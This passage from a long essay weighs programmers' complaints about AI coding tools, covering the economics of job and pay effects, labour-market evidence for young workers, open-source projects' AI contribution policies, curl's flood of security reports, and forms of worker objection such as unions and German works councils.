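| Pay saved in the first year | $800,000 | $120,000 |
| Cost of the replacement | $150,000 | $40,000 |
| Compensation of six months' pay | $400,000 | $60,000 |
| Employer's gain in the first year | $250,000 | $20,000 |

The $40,000 covers the agent and the time that colleagues spend checking its work. The company would still have saved money in both cases after paying everyone it dismissed. The rule would block or delay only replacements that save too little for the employer to afford any compensation. Employers would have to share some of the gain with the people who lose their jobs, which is a much smaller demand than ending automation.

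Her past still matters to this complaint. If the company gave each clerk six months' pay, she can consistently ask for the same. If it gave them nothing and she knew, a former clerk could fairly ask why she didn't object. She can answer that she should have, and that the clerks should have had what she is asking for now. If she didn't know, because she worked for a software supplier and never met the clerks, she can hardly be blamed for staying silent, though she may still wish she had asked. In all of these cases, the company that dismissed the clerks has no good reason to refuse to discuss her proposal.

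### Objecting to the terms

The argument is persuasive largely because it relies on treating every complaint about AI coding tools as a complaint about automation itself. Many programmers who complain use the tools daily. They may accept that machines will take over much of the coding but object to how fast this is happening, how their employer is introducing the tools, or who gets the money.

Programmers who object to the speed at which their work is being automated have to show that it is faster than the automation they brought to others. They can't assume that clerks had it easier, since payroll software could put twenty of them out of work the weekend a company switched to it. Programmers' strongest argument concerns the trade as a whole. Office software took decades to spread, which gave some people time to retire or retrain, while coding agents went from handling about an hour's work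 to handling a day's or more in less than two years. Only evidence can settle how many programmers will lose their jobs, and how soon, but the less warning they get, the stronger the case for notice and retraining.

A complaint about terms might concern notice, severance pay, training, or a say in how the tools are introduced. Programmers who make it should expect people to ask whether their own customers' staff got any of these. Even if the answer is no, they can consistently think that everyone should get them.

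Thudfactor mainly objects to who benefits from automation. The essay accepts that people are better off without round-the-clock silk mills or an industry that once employed 90,000 people to harvest and ship ice. It also describes how the Jacquard loom, which read patterns from punched cards, took over work that children had done by climbing through the loom, but left their families without the income. Thudfactor thinks most of the benefits of automation now go to the people who own the machines, and cites figures that put growth since 1979 at 67% for US productivity and 11% for workers' pay. Economists dispute the size of that gap, which depends partly on whose pay they count and how they adjust for inflation, but a smaller gap would still support the complaint.

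The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816, and people now often use their name for anyone who dislikes new technology. In *The Machine Breakers* (1952), the historian Eric Hobsbawm argued that many machine breakers were not hostile to machines as such. The Luddites of the Midlands attacked old and new machines alike to force employers to give way on wages and other matters at a time when trade unions were illegal, a tactic Hobsbawm called "collective bargaining by riot". He accepted that other workers did oppose labour-saving machines, chiefly because they feared unemployment and a lower standard of living. A programmer who objects to the terms of automation therefore has more in common with many of the Luddites than one who objects to the tools themselves.

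People also confuse the right to object with the power to block. A programmer who has every right to object can still lose the argument, and her employer may go ahead after hearing her out. If each displaced worker had a veto, any one of the twenty clerks could have stopped a saving of $800,000 a year. When Ptacek writes that programmers are "not East Coast dockworkers" and won't stop progress on their own, he is talking about bargaining power. Dockworkers have a strong union, but that doesn't give them a stronger moral claim than programmers have.

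Programmers who have automated other people's work keep their legal and contractual rights even if it is inconsistent of them to object to the automation of their own. If a programmer's contract gives her three months' notice, she is entitled to it, whatever happened to the clerks whose work she automated.

### Code used for training without consent

Some programmers also have a complaint that doesn't depend on losing their jobs. Developers trained AI coding tools on code that programmers had published, in most cases without asking their permission.

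Ptacek answers this with another, much ruder argument about hypocrisy. He defers to lawyers on the legal question but tells software developers to drop the subject, because "No profession has demonstrated more contempt for intellectual property." He says the typical developer treats *Star Wars* and Daft Punk as common property, and that developers have built worldwide piracy networks and mocked anyone who tried to protect a television show.

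Nikhil Suresh, who runs a software consultancy, replied on his blog, Ludicity, in *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*. Suresh grants that a lot of developers like piracy and argue about it in bad faith, but he denies that this makes it acceptable for enormous companies to take billions of dollars from working people. Hardly anyone is consistent about ethics, he says, yet murder is still illegal. He would rather Ptacek were angry at Mark Zuckerberg than at the people who have devoted their lives to maintaining Postgres, a free database that much of the economy runs on. Suresh doesn't reply to the passage about jobs, though the same reasoning would apply to it.

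His example of the Postgres developers is the strongest part of the reply. Ptacek accuses programmers as a group, but an individual who complains after twenty years of maintaining a free database may never have pirated a film. Even a developer who did pirate one copied it to watch at home, while an AI company copies code to build a product it sells, sometimes in competition with the code's author. Developers who ran piracy services for profit could not draw that distinction as easily.

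Ptacek also makes an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's past conduct. He writes that LLMs "digest code further than you do", and that anyone who denies a typeface designer's claim to the shape of a letter can't be possessive about a red-black tree, a textbook way of keeping data in order. This is persuasive for textbook methods, which every programmer copies from somebody, but much less so when a tool reproduces a long and distinctive piece of someone's code word for word.

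Programmers who publish code have usually consented to some uses and not others. The MIT licence, one of the most common, lets anyone copy, change and sell the code as long as they keep the author's copyright notice with it. The GNU General Public License (GPL) also requires anyone who distributes a program built on the code to release that program's source code on the same terms. An author who chose the MIT licence therefore has little ground to object to companies making money from her code, though she can object if they remove her name. An author who chose the GPL can object that a company took her code without giving anything back. Programmers have less reason to object when the code is something they wrote at work, because it normally belongs to their employer and the employer's consent is what counts.

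In November 2022, programmers who had published code under such licences sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over GitHub Copilot. They argued mainly that Copilot reproduced code without the notices programmers had attached and that the companies had broken the licences, rather than bringing an ordinary claim of copyright infringement. By July 2024, a federal judge in California had dismissed most of the claims. The judge rejected the claim about missing notices because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code, but let the claim about broken licences continue. The programmers then appealed the ruling on notices. A judgment on either claim would settle the companies' obligations under those laws and licences, but not whether they should have asked the programmers first.

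The payroll software raises the same question about consent. To write it, the programmer almost certainly asked the clerks how they handled overtime, sick pay and the odd cases that no manual covered. She built their replacement partly from what they told her. They got no share of the savings and may not have known why she was asking. The clerks were at least paid for the time they spent talking to her, whereas many open-source authors wrote their code unpaid and never met the people who trained a model on it. But if she now thinks companies should ask programmers before building a replacement from their work, and pay them for it, she should think the same about the clerks.

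## Whether programmers stand to lose jobs or pay

A programmer may lose her job because a coding agent can do her work for less, even if the total number of programming jobs doesn't fall. When software becomes cheaper to write, customers may buy so much more of it that employers need as many programmers as before, or more.

### Why higher output can mean more jobs or fewer

Suppose programmers' pay is the only cost of making software, and competition forces companies to pass every saving on to their customers. If each programmer produces A times as much for the same pay, the price falls to 1/A of what it was. How much more software people then buy depends on the elasticity of demand (written ε), which measures how strongly the quantity bought responds when the price falls. If the elasticity is constant, they buy A^ε times as much. Each programmer now produces A times as much, so the number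 of programmers employed is multiplied by:

A^ε / A = A^(ε−1)

At an elasticity of 1, the work for the extra sales takes up exactly the time saved. Programmers lose jobs if the elasticity is below 1 and gain them if it is above 1. With A = 1.5, close to the lower estimate for the company that doubled its pull requests, employment falls by 18% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises by 50% at an elasticity of 2.

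But software companies also pay for servers, sales staff and customer support. Suppose programmers are half of the cost, and the other half stays the same for each unit sold. The price then falls only to 0.5/1.5 + 0.5 = 0.83 of what it was. At an elasticity of 2, customers buy 1.44 times as much. Since each programmer produces 1.5 times as much, employment becomes 1.44/1.5 = 0.96 of what it was, a fall of about 4% instead of a rise of 50%.

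| Elasticity of demand | Jobs, if programmers are the whole cost | Jobs, if programmers are half the cost | Pay, if it changes instead of jobs (programmers are the whole cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −18% | −27% | −33% |
| 1 | no change | −20% | no change |
| 2 | +50% | −4% | +22% |

The last column shows how much pay would have to change, by a factor of A^((ε−1)/ε), to keep the number of programmers employed the same. In practice, both jobs and pay usually change, so programmers can lose pay even if hardly any are dismissed.

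Larger productivity gains make the other costs matter more. If programmers became five times as productive but accounted for only half the original cost, the price could not fall below half its original level. Employment would fall by 44% at an elasticity of demand of 2, and the elasticity would have to be above 3 for programmers to keep all their jobs.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the elasticity of demand for software, and it surely differs between kinds of software. A company needs only one payroll system and won't buy a second if the price halves. But the online shop with the faulty discount codes may have a list of improvements it could never afford. The iPhone figures are discouraging because the number of new apps roughly doubled while the total use of each month's new apps did not rise.

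The elasticity can also change over time. The economist James Bessen found that nineteenth-century machines automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew because people who had owned very few clothes bought many more. Once people had plenty, further labour savings reduced the number of jobs. The number of programmers has also grown enormously since FORTRAN made them more productive, but computers became vastly cheaper over the same decades, so we can't tell from that growth how much of the extra demand came from cheaper programming.

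The formula also assumes that prices fall. Genre and Parpais, who analysed a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, report that the firms expected AI to raise their productivity over the next three years and to reduce employment moderately, but did not expect to cut their selling prices much. If prices don't fall at all, customers have no reason to buy more, and a 1.5-fold productivity gain cuts the number of programmers needed by a third. But most of these firms don't sell software, and a firm that writes software for its own use benefits from the lower cost even if it doesn't cut its prices.

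By contrast, Banque de France (2026) found in a survey of euro-area firms that manufacturing and service firms using AI more intensively tended to expect higher employment growth. Firms that are growing anyway may have more money to spend on AI, so this doesn't show that AI creates jobs.

A programmer can get a rough idea of her risk by asking what her employer would do if her team finished this year's work in six months. If customers are waiting to pay for more software, she has less to fear. If the team maintains an insurer's claims system on a fixed budget, the employer will probably cut staff.

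### Tasks that agents take over and tasks that appear

The formula treats AI as making programmers faster at everything, but agents take over some tasks and leave others. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), describe production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. When machines take over a task, people lose that work, but the product gets cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. New tasks also arise in which people have the advantage, and these give people more work.

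If a piece of software takes ten hours of programmers' work and agents take over four of them, sales have to rise by 67% to keep everyone employed. If customers also start paying for two hours of new work, such as designing limits on what an agent may do with their data, each sale needs eight hours, and a 25% rise is enough. Extra hours spent checking the agent's code also keep programmers employed, but they raise the cost without giving customers anything new.

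Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in the United States, new tasks roughly made up for automated ones in the four decades after the Second World War, but not in the three decades after that. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), a French Treasury paper, argues, more hopefully, that new jobs offset the lost ones in past technological revolutions. Both can be right, since they cover different periods. Even when new jobs replace lost ones, they may not go to the people who lost their jobs.

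Acemoglu and Restrepo also argue that workers have most to fear from "so-so technologies", which are just good enough to replace people but hardly cheaper. An agent that costs almost as much as the programmer it replaces barely lowers the price of software, so people buy little more of it and the programmer's job is lost for little gain. Programmers who think the tools are mediocre could therefore still lose their jobs if managers are determined to use them.

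### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at American firms they could follow from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how well LLMs could do their tasks, then compared employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

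They found no widespread job losses. Employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

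The 19% gap arose because employers hired fewer young workers for exposed jobs, while the rate at which young workers left or lost those jobs fell. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people used Anthropic's Claude mainly to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their results are descriptive and don't establish that AI caused the gap. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations fell from 17.9 points to 9.1 when they adjusted for the share of workers who had been to college. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8.0 points, which could be due to chance. Education may be the real explanation, for instance if employers have cut back on graduates for other reasons. Or AI may be affecting graduates in particular, because LLMs are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The gap was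 also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the decline began before AI could have caused it. Vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year, although ChatGPT appeared only in November. On their account, employment then shrank because people kept leaving and firms weren't replacing them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. That is a good reply, but the timing also counts against coding agents as the main cause. The gap had already reached 15% by July 2025 and grew by only four percentage points over the next eleven months, no faster than before, even though agents were spreading quickly.

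The pattern is similar in France. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compared hiring and departures in occupations more and less exposed to AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That is about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations, though AI may not account for all of them.

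Young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed, so much of the fall in hiring may be due to fewer posts coming free. Firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. Fewer openings are bad for someone looking for a first job, but that is different from companies replacing their staff.

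Canadian researchers have also found that the difficulty is in getting hired. According to The Logic, Bank of Canada researchers estimated that the gap in job-finding rates between the workers most and least exposed to AI widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. The two groups lost or left jobs at almost the same rate. But a recent Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, MoneySense reports.

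### Software developers in particular

Programmers are only part of the exposed workforce, and the American gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations. In the August 2025 version of their paper, they reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that the number of older workers in the same exposed occupations held steady or grew.

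*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) uses Statistics Canada's monthly labour survey to track coding-intensive jobs, such as software engineer and web designer. Between November 2022 and December 2025, employment in these jobs grew about as fast as in others. The gains went mainly to people aged 30 to 49, while the number of coders under 30 stagnated.

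Part of that reflects slower job growth for young Canadians in general. Over those three years, employment grew by about 5% among people aged 15 to 29 and by about 10% among people aged 30 to 49, whether or not AI could do much of their work. A surge in international students looking for jobs and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom may also have played a part, and Mehdi and Frenette don't try to separate these causes from AI.

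The evidence up to 2025 or mid-2026 doesn't show that programmers as a whole were losing their jobs, but becoming a programmer did get harder, probably for several reasons, possibly including AI. These figures mostly reflect employers' reactions to older tools. Companies take months or years to change the size of their workforce, so the effect of agents that can do a day's work or more may not have appeared yet.

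### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Employers attribute only a small share of job cuts to AI, although company announcements give the impression that it is already replacing people in large numbers. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts layoffs announced by American employers, found that employers gave AI as the reason for about 55,000 job cuts in 2025, just under 5% of the total. In Canada, about 6% of the businesses that used AI told Statistics Canada that they had reduced employment because of it. Only 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services, so this is less than 1% of all businesses. *AI on the Horizon*, from the Canadian research organisation Signal49, describes layoffs caused by AI as largely non-existent in the country.

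Employers have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Saying that software now does the work makes an executive sound more competent than admitting to hiring too many people in 2021 or losing customers. A company that sells AI tools also advertises them by announcing that it needs fewer staff. DG Trésor finds that firms sometimes cite AI to hide other reasons for cuts, although the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, the industries where it can do most.

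Some layoffs are connected to AI even though AI hasn't taken over the work. A company may dismiss programmers to pay for data centres, or because it expects next year's models to replace them. If AI agents can't do the work, the remaining programmers will have to do it or the company will have to hire again.

Employers may also understate the effect of AI, since a manager can leave junior posts empty without laying anyone off or announcing anything. National averages may also miss some job losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a study by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college graduates exposed to AI in California.

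AI is a plausible cause of announced layoffs if the company kept its products going with fewer people, cut most deeply where agents are most useful, and had not been losing money. If it cut recruiters, salespeople and programmers alike after two bad quarters, AI probably had little to do with it. Advertisements for the same jobs a year later, perhaps in a country where wages are lower, would also suggest that AI had not replaced the workers.

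### Juniors and seniors

Some programmers can lose while others gain, even if the number of programming jobs holds up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes for codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and makes tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice and mentoring, more valuable. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. A programmer with 15 years' experience also knows undocumented details, such as a difference in how the company's phone app handles discount codes, and can use an agent without being misled by it.

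Junior programmers may lose pay as well as job offers. *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Desikan, 2026) describes a junior engineer at a large San Francisco company who called himself "basically a proxy to Claude Code", passing his manager's instructions on to the tool. He grieved that anyone could now have a skill he had taken years to build. The spread of that skill is also a reason to expect lower pay, because employers need not offer as much to fill a job that more people can do, even when the number of jobs is growing.

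A shortage of juniors now means a shortage of experienced programmers later. Each company would rather hire programmers whom others have trained, so companies may together train too few beginners. Current seniors could then earn more in ten years, unless AI agents can do senior work by then too. *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that three in ten developers in Adaptavist's survey said AI was already harming their career progression. Respondents mentioned a lack of hands-on learning and a squeeze on people in mid-career. These are developers' own impressions, but they suggest that seniority alone doesn't protect programmers' careers.

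### Richer and poorer countries

Desikan argues that engineers in cities like Bangalore are especially at risk because their place in the world economy depends on demand for cheap code. His essay draws on engineers' own writing, conversations with former colleagues, and more than four million Hacker News and Reddit posts and comments. These sources are good evidence of how programmers see the change, though Hacker News leans towards founders and senior engineers, and posts can't show how many offshore jobs have been lost.

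A hypothetical example shows why offshore work could be vulnerable. A job takes 100 hours, and a programmer costs $100 an hour in the United States and $25 in India. Sending the work abroad also takes ten hours of an American manager's time, at $100 an hour.

| | Done in the US | Sent to India |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours, by hand | $10,000 | $3,500 |
| 10 hours, with an agent | $1,000 | $1,250 |

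The agent costs about the same in both countries, so the table leaves it out. Cheaper labour saved $6,500 when the job was long, but now that the job is short, the saving no longer covers the cost of coordinating the work. This result assumes ten hours of coordination. If the Indian firm needs only five, it is still cheaper, at $750. Indian programmers can also use agents to build and sell products of their own, without an American client, although a subscription at an American price takes a much larger share of their pay.

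### Workers and owners

When a tool lets a programmer do 40 hours' work in 30, she could go home early, her employer could give her more work, or customers could pay less. Desikan calls the struggle over the ten saved hours the problem of the "AI vampire", a phrase borrowed from the programmer Steve Yegge. Simon Willison, a programmer who chooses his own hours and projects, can run four agents at once but is worn out by about 11 in the morning.

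So far employers do not seem to have shared much of the gain through pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the adjustment was showing up in employment, not base pay. But in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they note that base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which make up much of what many programmers at big technology companies earn. A programmer who owns shares in her employer gets part of the gain as an owner, while a contractor gets none of it. Part of the gain also goes to the companies that sell the models, and that part grows as programmers use more tokens.

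Average pay can also be misleading. If a company stops hiring juniors, its average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise. Better evidence would be changes in what the same people earn or in what employers offer for the same job.

Hiring has slowed in all three countries, which makes it harder for even a programmer whose job is safe to get a raise by threatening to leave. Whether her employer still owes her a share of the gain is a moral question, and the same answer would apply to the payroll clerks.

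### Using the tools while wishing that nobody did

Many programmers use AI every day and also say they wish it had never arrived. It may be rational to do both. Suppose a company employs 90 programmers and its customers want a fixed amount of software. If all 90 use the tools and produce 1.5 times as much, the company needs only 60.

| | Nobody else uses the tools | Everybody else uses the tools |
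|---|---|---|
| She doesn't use them | Keeps her job | Probably loses her job |
| She uses them | Keeps her job and stands out | Has two chances in three of keeping her job |

She is better off using the tools whatever the others do. The same is true of all 90 programmers, so they all use the tools, and 30 lose jobs they would have kept if nobody had used them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if they had all chosen differently. Her wish is about what everyone does, but she can decide only for herself.

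Programmers can lose out even without layoffs. If a manager judges programmers by comparing them with each other, the first to use an agent looks impressive. Once they all use one, the manager expects more from everybody, and nobody stands out. Those who enjoy coding by hand have then given it up for an advantage they no longer have.

Agreeing to hold back would be hard. If all 90 did so, a rival company could use the tools, charge less and take customers, and more of the 90 might lose their jobs than if they had adopted the tools. Programmers in one country face the same problem if those in another use the tools.

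Wishing the tools away is rational only if they leave programmers with fewer jobs, lower pay or less enjoyable work. If cheaper software made customers want twice as much of it, the company would need 120 programmers, and a programmer who wished the tools away to protect her job would be mistaken. Without the tools, customers pay for 90 people to do what 60 could do, so programmers can be better off without AI while the country as a whole is worse off.

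Widespread use doesn't show that programmers welcome the tools. If 85 of 90 programmers use an agent every day, some may love it, and others may be afraid to be the only one without it. A manager could find out by asking them anonymously whether they would still use it if their colleagues didn't, and whether they would prefer a team in which nobody did.

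## Ways of objecting and what they achieve

The right way for a programmer to act on a good complaint about AI coding tools depends on the complaint. She can refuse to use the tools or leave her job in an afternoon, without anyone's agreement. A union contract may take years and needs the support of most of her colleagues.

### Refusing alone, or leaving

In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss people for almost any reason or none, including for refusing to use a tool, unless a contract or law forbids it. In August 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had told every engineer to start using AI coding tools by the end of the week. He called those who hadn't to a Saturday meeting and fired the ones who had no good reason.

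The legal exceptions are narrow, and none protects a preference for writing code by hand. Employers generally have to accommodate a disability or a sincere religious belief unless doing so would cause them real hardship. Many states also protect people who refuse to break the law, which could help a programmer whose manager tells her to illegally paste patient records into a chatbot.

Federal labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of seven workers whom Washington Aluminum had fired for walking out of a bitterly cold factory. A programmer who asks for time to learn a coding agent is therefore safer if two colleagues ask with her. But the law excludes most managers, and it generally doesn't protect people who stay at work on full pay while refusing part of the job. Programmers who jointly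 refused to use a coding agent but kept coding could therefore be unprotected.

Leaving is legally safer but can be expensive. If a programmer earns $120,000 a year and takes three months to find another job, she loses $30,000. That equals six years of the enjoyment the tools took away if she values it at $5,000 a year, or two years if she values it at $15,000. She can avoid most of the cost by looking while still employed, and by asking interviewers what the company measures and who decides when to use an agent. Changing jobs won't help if every employer gives the same answers.

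### Rules within a team

A team can often change how it reviews code without asking anyone senior. It might limit the size of pull requests, make authors explain their changes, or let reviewers send work back unread. These rules are meant to reduce the work that authors leave to reviewers, and a reviewer can apply them without knowing whether an AI wrote the code.

The Rust compiler team has moved to let reviewers reject burdensome pull requests outright, as Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) note in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*. The effect on waiting times for review is not yet known, but the queue model from earlier suggests it could be large. In that model, pull requests wait an average of four days for a reviewer who can clear five a day and receives 4.75. If the reviewer rejects one in ten at a glance and the submitters drop them, the average falls to about 1.4 days.

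The gain is smaller if the authors resubmit, though their second attempts should be quicker to review. A size limit also does little if an author cuts a 1,500-line change into three pieces that make sense only together. The rules tend to break down when a manager rewards merged pull requests, because a reviewer who sends work back is keeping a colleague from meeting a target. The reviewer needs the manager to agree that sending work back is part of her job.

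### Rules for a whole project

Contributors to an open-source project have no common employer to decide who bears the burden of review, so maintainers write their own rules for outsiders. Some forbid AI contributions altogether. Robles and German, who studied these rules in *You can contribute if you* (2026), explain that submitting a change used to show that the contributor had put in some effort. That made a weak first attempt worth a maintainer's time, since the contributor might improve. Now a contributor can use an agent to produce the same submission with hardly any effort.

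Bans on AI-assisted code get the most attention, but they are a minority of AI policies. Hora and colleagues found AI policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI-assisted code and 14.9% forbade it. Most of the permissive policies set conditions, and 67.3% of all the policies required substantial human involvement, such as understanding and testing the change. These percentages exclude the great majority of projects, which have no policy.

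Four of the best-known restrictions have different aims:

| Project | What the rule forbids | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo, a version of Linux | Any content made with the help of AI language tools | Adopted April 2024; still posted a year later |
| NetBSD, an operating system | Committing LLM-generated code without written approval from the core team | Added to the guidelines in May 2024 |
| QEMU, which emulates computers | Contributions known or suspected to include AI output | Still in the documentation in August 2026, despite a proposal to relax it |
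| Zig, a programming language | LLM-written code or prose, and LLM editing, translation, brainstorming and bug-finding | In force in July 2026 |

Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) cites copyright, quality and ethics, and allows the council to reconsider if a tool appears that raises none of these concerns. It covers contributions to Gentoo itself, so Gentoo can still package software that others wrote with AI. NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024) puts the restriction on LLM-generated code under an existing rule against "tainted" code, which is code the project may not have the right to distribute.

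QEMU's ban had a similar legal basis. Contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the project doubted that anyone could do so for AI output. When Berrangé proposed the ban in *docs* in June 2025, he wrote that it was best to "start strict and safe, then relax". In May 2026, Bonzini (2026) proposed in *docs/devel* that contributors be allowed to use AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Maintainers could agree to exceptions. He argued that the tools had improved, that projects accepting AI-assisted code had met no serious legal trouble, and that these kinds of change would be easy to remove if they turned out to contain copyrighted material.

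Another QEMU developer, Peter Maydell, objected to letting individual maintainers waive the limits. He argued that this is reasonable if the limits exist to save maintainers work, but not if they exist to contain copyright problems, because the whole project bears that risk. Bonzini had given both reasons for the limits. Maydell was also wary of AI-written documentation, because code at least has to compile and pass tests. Michael Tsirkin replied that AI is very helpful to people who aren't native English speakers. In late August, QEMU's *Code provenance* page still contained the original ban.

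Zig's *Code of Conduct* is much stricter. People may write in their own language and leave readers to translate, but they may not run a draft through a chatbot to fix the spelling. The makers of Bun, a program written in Zig that runs JavaScript, sped up its compilation about fourfold in their own copy of Zig, but said in April 2026 that the ban was why they didn't plan to offer the change to the main project. At least one Zig developer gave technical reasons for not wanting the change.

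None of these projects can reliably detect AI-written code. A contributor who uses an agent, understands the result and doesn't disclose it will usually go undetected, while someone who writes long, polished descriptions may be suspected. NetBSD's rule is probably the easiest to uphold because it binds the limited group of developers with permission to change the code, who have reputations to lose. QEMU contributors sign a statement about where their code came from, so breaking the ban means signing something they know is doubtful.

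Rules about conduct are easier to enforce than rules about tools. In the policies that Hora and colleagues studied, the most common response to AI slop was to close the pull request with little or no review. Kilo Code, an AI coding tool, tells contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at a time. PocketBase, which makes database software, temporarily stopped accepting them from anyone but existing collaborators. Closing submissions to outsiders reduces the load but also turns away good newcomers. Some maintainers have instead barred AI only from easy tasks with instructions, which they reserve for people learning the project.

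### What happened when curl stopped paying

The curl project tried several ways to stop the many worthless security reports it was receiving. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, first required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026). Banned reporters could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. On 31 January 2026 curl ended its bug bounty, which had paid up to $10,000 for a report of a critical flaw.

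The worthless reports did stop, but better AI models are at least as likely an explanation as the end of the bounty. In early February Stenberg said that ending the bounty might not have made much difference. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, he reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the change came in March, when curl returned to the HackerOne platform, still without rewards. Many other projects were also seeing more and better reports.

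The workload then grew, as reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate and 15–16% described real vulnerabilities. At the worst point, 100 reports had contained three to five real flaws. In the time it once took to receive 100 reports, curl was now getting about 200, containing about 31. A real vulnerability needs a fix and a public advisory, whereas a false report needs only a reply. Curl took no vulnerability reports in July, as *curl summer of bliss* (2026) had announced. Since 26 October it has handled the less serious reports in public, hoping that outsiders will share the work. In a post on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg describes the key maintainers as overloaded and expects no relief for months.

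People have told Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. He replies, also on daniel.haxx.se, that the reported flaws are real and that ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed. A maintainer can reject an unwanted feature however it was written, but she can't reject an accurate report of a security flaw. Curl now needs more people, which a rule for contributors can't provide, and Stenberg has asked companies that depend on curl to pay for some.

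### Open letters

Employees without a union can still make public demands of their employer. In November 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter organised by Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. They warned that the company's rush into AI threatened jobs, democracy and the climate, and asked for ordinary employees to have a say in how Amazon uses AI and in AI-related layoffs. Amazon had announced 14,000 corporate job cuts the month before, and announced about 16,000 more in January 2026.

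A protest letter works only if the employer fears what may follow. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed one against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract. Those employees were asking Google to give up a single contract, which it could do easily. The Amazon signatories asked for a say in decisions about the company's biggest investment, and they signed anonymously, so the company couldn't tell which valuable engineers it might lose.

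They had reason to be careful, because in April 2020 Amazon fired two leaders of the same group, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa. Federal labour officials found merit in their complaint that the firings were illegal retaliation, and Amazon settled in September 2021, 17 months after the firings.

### Union contracts

Unlike a letter, a union contract binds the employer. ZeniMax Workers United represents more than 300 people who test games at ZeniMax, a group of studios owned by Microsoft. In December 2023 it won a commitment that Microsoft would tell the union if AI might affect its members' work and would bargain over the effects if asked. The full contract, which members ratified in June 2025, kept protections on AI and added limits on arbitrary dismissal and a way to challenge it.

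Under these terms, the workers get warning and a chance to negotiate, but they have no veto. In July 2025 Microsoft announced about 9,000 layoffs, including at ZeniMax's studios. The union also started from an unusually good position, since Microsoft had promised not to oppose it and recognised it in January 2023. Even so, the first contract took almost two and a half years.

After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI software. Writers may use it if the studio agrees. Programmers could ask for the same clause, but the screenwriters had a long-established union that could shut down production across an industry, and few American programmers have a union at all. Programmers at the *New York Times* do, and in late 2024 they won a first contract that lets the company dismiss them only for just cause. A programmer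 who refuses an instruction could still be dismissed under such a clause, but the employer would have to defend the dismissal to an outside arbitrator.

### Works councils in Germany

In Germany, employees in workplaces with at least five staff can elect a works council, which has legal rights whether or not there is a union. Its strongest right over technology is that an employer needs its agreement to introduce any system capable of monitoring how employees behave or perform, even if monitoring isn't the purpose. If they can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. A leaderboard of token use would almost certainly need the council's agreement, and so would most company-run coding agents that log what each user does.

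The employer must also inform and consult the council when it plans to use AI, and since 2021 the council has been able to bring in an expert to assess the AI at the employer's expense. If new technology changes people's jobs so much that they lack the skills to do them, the council has a say in their training. That could help a programmer who has been given an agent and no time to learn it.

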